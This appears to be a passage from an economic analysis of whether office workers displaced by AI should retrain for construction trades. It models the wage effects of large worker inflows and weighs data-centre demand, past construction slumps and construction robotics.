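Estimating and scheduling are probably quite exposed to AI. Estimators measure quantities from drawings, look up prices and add up costs, while schedulers work out which tasks have to come first. Most of the information they use is already digital. Part of a project manager's job is harder to automate because it involves dealing with late deliveries, angry subcontractors and work that doesn't match the drawings. But AI could take over project managers' reports and budgets and let each manager handle more projects.

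Forecasts for particular occupations are too rough to settle the question. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) scores 236 occupations, mostly in offices and health care, on the extent to which AI could complete whole sequences of tasks without human help. It projects that 93.2 percent of them will reach "moderate" risk in the San Francisco area by 2030. The study covers the business group, which normally includes cost estimators, but leaves out the group that includes construction managers.

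A warning that applies to nearly every job, including that of a judge, doesn't help anyone choose between them. The scores also depend heavily on how fast Gupta and Kumar assume employers will adopt AI. With their settings for 2030, an occupation that scores 0.45 in San Francisco would score 0.34 for the same work in New York, which is just below the threshold for moderate risk.

How long the nearby job would need to last to pay as much as a trade matters more to a displaced worker. Suppose a 45-year-old can get an estimating job at $60,000, but would have to take a $45,000 job if AI later eliminated it. They could instead train as an electrician now, starting at half the median wage and reaching the full median after five years. The table shows how much more the trade would pay in total by age 62. The last column averages over everyone who starts training, using the dropout rates from the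 Washington study and assuming that those who leave take the $45,000 job.

| How long the $60,000 job lasts | Trade's advantage for those who qualify | Average for everyone who starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $184,000 | $78,000 |
| 5 years | $139,000 | $33,000 |
| 10 years | $64,000 | −$42,000 |
| Until age 62 | −$41,000 | −$147,000 |

Someone certain to finish the apprenticeship would do better in the trade unless the office job lasted more than 14 years. For someone with average odds of finishing, the office job would be better if it lasted more than about seven years. Discounting future earnings would favour the office job slightly more.

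It is hard to predict anything about AI seven years ahead, so the choice depends partly on how much risk the household can take. Taking the office job doesn't rule out a trade later, but someone who lost the estimating job at 50 and only then began an apprenticeship would have seven years at full pay before 62, instead of 12.

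## Would wages and demand in the trades hold up?

A million extra construction workers would probably lower construction pay by 5 to 13 percent, and three million would lower it by 12 to 32 percent. Licences and scarce training places would protect journeymen's pay for several years, so pay would fall first for helpers and people in unlicensed trades. Demand is harder to predict over the five years of an apprenticeship, because much of the current growth comes from data centres and construction is prone to deep slumps.

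### How far would an inflow cut pay?

If more people want to work in construction and customers order no more building than before, employers will take on the newcomers only at lower wages. A simple formula gives the size of the fall:

New wage ÷ old wage = (old workforce ÷ new workforce)^(1/σ)

Here σ measures how readily employers take on more workers as wages fall. If σ is 1.5, a 1 percent wage cut leads employers to hire about 1.5 percent more workers. Levy Yeyati uses the same formula for all the jobs that take in displaced workers, assuming σ is 1.5 in the main case and using 3 and 6 as checks.

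The table starts from the 6.4 million jobs in construction and extraction. It also shows when an apprentice electrician would get ahead of a $45,000 fallback job, using the earlier example with the median wage and yearly pay steps from 50 to 90 percent. Without an inflow of workers, that happens in the sixth year. The payback dates assume that electricians' pay falls as much as everyone else's and that all of the fall happens before training starts.

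| σ | Pay, one million more workers | Payback | Pay, three million more workers | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.5% | Year 9 | −31.9% | Never |
| 1.5 | −9.2% | Year 7 | −22.6% | Year 19 |
| 3 | −4.7% | Year 6 | −12.0% | Year 8 |
| 6 | −2.4% | Year 6 | −6.2% | Year 7 |

Switching to the trades would be less profitable but still worthwhile if one million workers entered. Three million entrants, fewer than a quarter of the 13 million displaced workers in the narrow count, could make the switch no longer worthwhile.

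The formula counts only growth in the workforce. A former analyst who replaces a retiring plumber doesn't increase it, so a million office workers could enter the trades over several years without affecting pay if a million fewer other people entered. Lower pay would also drive some existing workers out. If 300,000 left, a million entrants would cut wages by about 7 percent instead of 9, assuming σ is 1.5.

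Fallback pay might fall too, since displaced workers who stay out of the trades will compete for other jobs. If it fell by the same percentage as trade pay, workers would earn less either way, but the payback date would not change and a trade would be as good a choice as before.

### What is a realistic value for σ?

Norway offers the best evidence, because many foreign workers entered some of its building trades and hardly any entered others. After the European Union took in Poland and other new members in 2004, labour migration to Norway rose from a couple of thousand people a year to about 25,000 in 2012, and most went into construction. But insurers and building inspectors require qualified people for electrical work and plumbing, and Norway typically did not accept foreign qualifications in these trades. By 2013, immigrants made up almost half the workforce in several unlicensed trades.

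*Labour Immigration and Union Strength* (Finseraas, Røed and Schøne, 2018) compared Norwegian workers trained for licensed jobs with those trained for unlicensed ones. Among people who stayed in the same job, hourly pay in the unlicensed group fell behind by about 1 percent in 2004–08 and by 4.6 percent in 2009–13. Over the 11 years from 2003, the unlicensed group also spent about four months less in work than similar people in the licensed group.

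Finseraas and colleagues also estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in immigrants' share of a trade lowers its hourly pay by about 7.5 percent. If no Norwegians leave, raising that share from 10 to 20 percent enlarges the workforce by 12.5 percent. These figures imply a σ of about 1.5, with a range of about 1 to 3 given the estimate's margin of error. Finseraas and colleagues advise caution because their method assumes that licensing affected pay only through immigration. The method also compares pay with that in the licensed trades, so if electricians gained from cheaper carpenters, part of the pay gap is the electricians' gain.

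*Immigration and Wages*, an earlier study of the same industry by Bratsberg and Raaum (2012), predicts that 10 percent more immigration lowers construction wages by 0.6 percent. How large that effect is depends on immigrants' initial share of the workforce. If they made up a tenth of it, 10 percent more of them would enlarge the workforce by only 1 percent, and σ would be about 1.7. If they made up a twentieth, σ would be about 0.8.

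Other research suggests σ could be lower still. Daniel Hamermesh's survey of the field, *Labor Demand* (1993), put employers' response between 0.15 and 0.75. At 0.75, a million entrants would cut pay by about 18 percent. But Hamermesh's range assumes that firms produce the same amount as before. When labour gets cheaper, so does building, and customers order more of it. Bratsberg and Raaum found signs of this in prices, which rose more slowly for the kinds of building work where immigrants' share was growing. A σ of 1 to 3 therefore seems reasonable for construction, though the evidence comes from one small country with a strong economy.

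Strong unions did not prevent the loss among unprotected workers. Norwegian unions and employers negotiate wages nationally, and the inflow had no clear effect on native workers' union membership.

### Who would lose first?

Displaced office workers would start below journeyman level, so in their first years they would compete with helpers, labourers and other apprentices. They would also compete with workers in trades that most states let people enter without a personal licence, such as painting and carpentry. Science Norway, a research news site, describes the same split in Norway, where carpenters and painters had much smaller pay rises than plumbers and electricians.

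Helpers' pay would probably fall the most, because anyone who fails to get an apprenticeship can apply for a helper or labouring job. If half a million people did so, competing with the 1.1 million construction labourers, pay would fall by 22 percent with σ at 1.5, from the present median of $46,680 for labourers and helpers to about $36,400. In states with high minimum wages, some would end up without work instead. The usual advice to try a helper job first would still be sound, but the job would pay less.

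Apprentices in registered programmes have more protection, since their pay is a percentage of the journeyman rate. A surplus of applicants would lengthen the queue for places before it lowered wages. However, non-union contractors who set their own journeyman rates could cut both those rates and apprentice pay.

Journeymen might gain at first. A licensed electrician with two cheap helpers can finish more work, and cheaper framing and drywall let builders start more houses that need wiring. The best American evidence comes from the reverse case, when construction lost low-paid workers. *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2024) studies this loss using a federal deportation programme that reached different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013.

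US-born workers took between 21 and 63 percent of the lower-skilled jobs that immigrants had left. But the average county, with about half a million people, also lost just over 1,300 higher-skilled construction workers, 73 percent of whom were US-born. When builders can't find people to frame houses, they need fewer electricians. Over four years, the average county issued permits for about 2,600 fewer homes.

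Union journeymen's pay rose 4.6 percent relative to other local pay by the third year, but about half of that relative increase occurred because other wages fell. Howard and colleagues conclude that builders mostly built less instead of paying enough to attract replacements.

A more recent study, *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026), found similar results. It compared areas with large and small increases in immigration arrests in 2025 and found no sign that employers raised wages to attract US-born workers. In construction and the other sectors most affected, US-born men with no more than a high school education became less likely to have a job.

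Neither study tested whether more helpers would create jobs for skilled workers, though this is plausible if skilled workers lose jobs when helpers leave. A 48-year-old former manager may be less useful on a building site than the experienced labourer who left, and the benefit to journeymen would shrink as the newcomers qualified.

Licensing protected electricians in Norway because most of the newcomers could not get the necessary qualification. A displaced American can earn one in four or five years, so licensing in the US only delays competition, and the number of training places determines how many new competitors there are. If programmes doubled their intake in 2027, they would produce about 40,000 extra journeymen a year from 2032, or 200,000 by the end of 2036. Even if all of them worked in the five main trades, which have 2.4 million jobs, pay there would be only about 5 percent lower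 with σ at 1.5.

That protection depends on states and contractors keeping the rules. Near Columbus, contractors already use many more apprentices per journeyman than their own target allows. A state with tens of thousands of unemployed office workers might also face pressure to shorten the required hours or let unlicensed people do simple wiring. Either change would help newcomers get started but lower the pay they hope to reach.

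### Will the data-centre boom last long enough?

Data centres are now the main source of growth in construction work. Goldman Sachs estimates that the parts of construction that build them had 319,000 more jobs than trend in late 2026, equal to about 4 percent of the industry's 8.3 million jobs. Its estimate published around the start of June was 212,000. As Lichtenberg points out, the 319,000 isn't a count of people working on data centres.

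The boom continued into November, when specialty contractors on nonresidential projects, who include electricians and pipefitters, added 8,800 jobs while the economy as a whole lost 6,000. An economist at Capital Economics called data-centre work the "one area which continues to be a bright spot".

High costs and slow demand outside data centres have made contractors less confident, according to *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026). *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026) reports that construction employment rose in only half of metropolitan areas over the year, with Houston gaining the most jobs and Atlanta losing the most. Atlanta is one of the country's largest data-centre markets, so even a local data-centre boom doesn't guarantee that construction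 as a whole will grow.

Someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, by which time contractors will have finished most of the data centres now under construction. The apprentice's job prospects depend on whether companies keep starting new ones. Companies will put more than $1 trillion into AI worldwide in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the economy. But investors have begun to doubt that this spending will pay off, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026.

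Local opposition is a second threat. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Some projects will move to places with less opposition, but not every electrician can follow them.

The two risks partly offset each other for an office worker. If AI disappoints and companies stop building data centres, fewer office workers should lose their jobs. If AI replaces a quarter of them, it will presumably need a great deal of computing power. But Cameron notes that Goldman expects displacement to have a larger effect after 2027, so people could lose office jobs and start apprenticeships just as the first wave of building ends.

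Work on the power grid should last longer. BLS expects data centres and AI to add to electricity demand, which will require new infrastructure and upgrades to the national grid. Power-line workers and electricians would do much of that work, and the existing grid would need it even if the most ambitious AI plans failed.

### What happened to construction after 2008?

Demand for the trades can fall quickly, as it did in the last major slump. American construction employment fell 27 percent, from about 7.5 million in January 2008 to 5.4 million in January 2011, according to the government's payroll survey. Unemployment among construction workers reached 27 percent in February 2010. Construction employment did not return to its early-2008 level until 2019.

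Housebuilding fell much further, from more than 2 million homes started in 2005 to about 550,000 in 2009. Howard and colleagues cite an average of 1.1 million new homes a year since 2011, 30 percent below the long-run norm before the recession.

Apprentice numbers fell too. Labor Department counts of registered apprentices in all industries dropped by about 40 percent between 2003 and 2013, a period that includes the slump and the weak years after it. Ireland, where building had become a much larger part of the economy, is the extreme case. New apprentice registrations there fell from more than 8,000 in 2006 to about 1,200 in 2010.

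The timing of an apprenticeship therefore matters a great deal, and the best time to start is often when places are hardest to find. An American who began a five-year programme in 2006, near the peak, would have qualified in 2011, near the bottom, if the contractor had kept them on. Someone who got a place in 2010 would have qualified in 2015, when firms were hiring again.

The slump also shows that the wage formula leaves out lost work. With σ at 1.5, a 27 percent fall in demand should have cut pay by about 19 percent, but average hourly pay in construction kept rising in cash terms while millions of people lost work. Employers and unions rarely cut the hourly rate, so a surplus of workers first leads to layoffs, longer gaps between projects and smaller pay rises. Firms also tend to lay off their least experienced workers first, which raises the average pay of those who remain. For a late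 entrant, a "9 percent wage cut" might therefore mean 11 months at full pay and one month without work.

### Would households still hire tradespeople?

Office workers are also customers of the trades. A family that loses a $76,000 salary will still call a plumber for a burst pipe, but it will put off a new bathroom. Higher earners pay for a large share of home improvements, so a fall in professional incomes would hurt remodelling more than the same fall spread across all households.

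The direct job loss would probably be modest compared with the inflow of workers. If the households of all 13 million displaced workers each spent $2,000 less a year on building work, the industry would lose $26 billion a year. At the 3,450 jobs per $1 billion that Associated Builders and Contractors uses in its forecasts, that would eliminate about 90,000 jobs, or 1.4 percent of those in construction and extraction.

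Those losses would fall mainly on small residential firms, which are often the easiest way for late entrants to get into the trades. Even before any mass displacement of office workers, residential specialty contractors cut 25,100 jobs in the year to May 2026, while nonresidential ones added 57,400, according to DBIA.

Displaced workers could also take work away from tradespeople without joining a trade. People with more time and less money paint their own bedrooms, and some will do odd jobs for neighbours for cash. Licensing rules keep most of them from doing electrical work, but painters and handymen have no such protection.

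Demand for commercial work would also fall. Companies with a quarter fewer office staff need less space, and electricians earn a good deal from refitting offices when tenants change. Converting empty offices into flats would replace some of this work, though many towers are too deep or too expensive to convert.

### Could AI create more building work?

AI could also increase demand by making the economy richer or construction cheaper. In an estimate for Goldman, Briggs assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. If construction spending also rose 15 percent and each worker built as much as before, the industry would need about 960,000 more construction and extraction workers, almost enough to absorb a million entrants.

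The wage formula can include this by multiplying the old workforce by D, the level of demand at today's wages compared with now:

New wage ÷ old wage = (D × old workforce ÷ new workforce)^(1/σ)

A change in demand can affect tradespeople's pay more than a million new entrants would. With a million entrants and σ at 1.5, a 15 percent rise in demand would leave pay 0.4 percent below its present level. A 15 percent fall, just over half the size of the drop in employment after 2008, would leave it 18 percent below.

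The 15 percent gain is far from certain to reach the trades. If most of it goes to shareholders in AI companies, they may save it or spend it on things other than the skilled trades. The gain would also build up over a decade, while job losses could come in a single recession.

Lower building costs would help sooner. Suppose a remodelling job costs $20,000, including $8,000 for trade labour and $3,000 for design, estimating and administration. If AI halved the office costs and the contractor passed on the saving, the price would fall by $1,500, or 7.5 percent. Customers could then buy 8 percent more jobs for the same total spending, and each job would need as many hours from carpenters and electricians as before.

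### How much trade work can machines do?

Construction robots are already at work, mostly on large new sites where one task repeats hundreds of times. Dusty Robotics makes a machine that prints the floor plan on bare concrete to show crews where the walls and pipes go. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, and Schindler has a robot that drills and sets anchor bolts in lift shafts. Other machines tie reinforcing steel on bridge decks, finish drywall and place solar panels.

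Each of these machines takes over part of a job. An electrician still has to hang the conduit from the holes that Jaibot drills, pull the cable and test the circuit, and someone has to move the robot and check its work. The machines also need open floors and accurate digital plans, which a 1920s house doesn't have.

General-purpose humanoid robots are further from trade work. Figure, an American manufacturer, ran its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, where they loaded sheet-metal parts into a fixture. Every part was the same shape and arrived in the same place. A repair electrician has to find a hidden junction box, reach it around a water pipe and decide whether 60-year-old insulation is safe to disturb. Repair work should therefore be among the last electrical work to be automated.

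AI software is spreading faster because it needs no robot. Contractors can use it to answer calls, prepare quotes and measure quantities from drawings, and a technician can photograph a faulty boiler and get a list of likely causes. These tools might help beginners most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service staff by about 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

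If the same happened in the trades, late entrants could become useful sooner, but so could everyone else. Part of a journeyman's pay reflects how long it takes to learn to diagnose a fault. Software could make some of that knowledge less scarce, though it can't give a beginner manual skill or a licence.

Forecasts generally show better prospects for the trades than for office work. In 2023, Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman estimated that AI could automate 46 percent of the work in office and administrative support, compared with 6 percent in construction and extraction and 4 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. Those figures cover generative AI, which produces text, images and code, so they are a poor guide to what robots might do.

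*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about when machines would be able to do various tasks. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, or by about 2040. They expected machines to be able to do all but a few of the other tasks within a decade.

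The researchers in the survey underestimated how quickly AI would advance in some intellectual work. They expected it to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and it can already do that. Physical skills may not advance as fast, because robots need expensive hardware and can't practise in millions of real houses. Still, a forecast of 2040 deserves less confidence now than it did in 2023.

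Even if the forecast is right, 2040 falls within the working life of most people now thinking of retraining. A 45-year-old who starts in 2027 would qualify in 2032 and turn 62 in 2044. A machine that can wire a new house would still have to become cheaper than an electrician, satisfy inspectors and insurers, and then be made to work in old houses. That could easily take until the 45-year-old retires, but a 25-year-old would still have another 20 years of work ahead.

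Apprentices may feel the effects before journeymen do, because robots and prefabrication are taking over drilling, measuring, carrying and fetching, which are among the first tasks a beginner gets. A contractor who needs fewer people for that work has less reason to train anyone, even while experienced electricians remain scarce.
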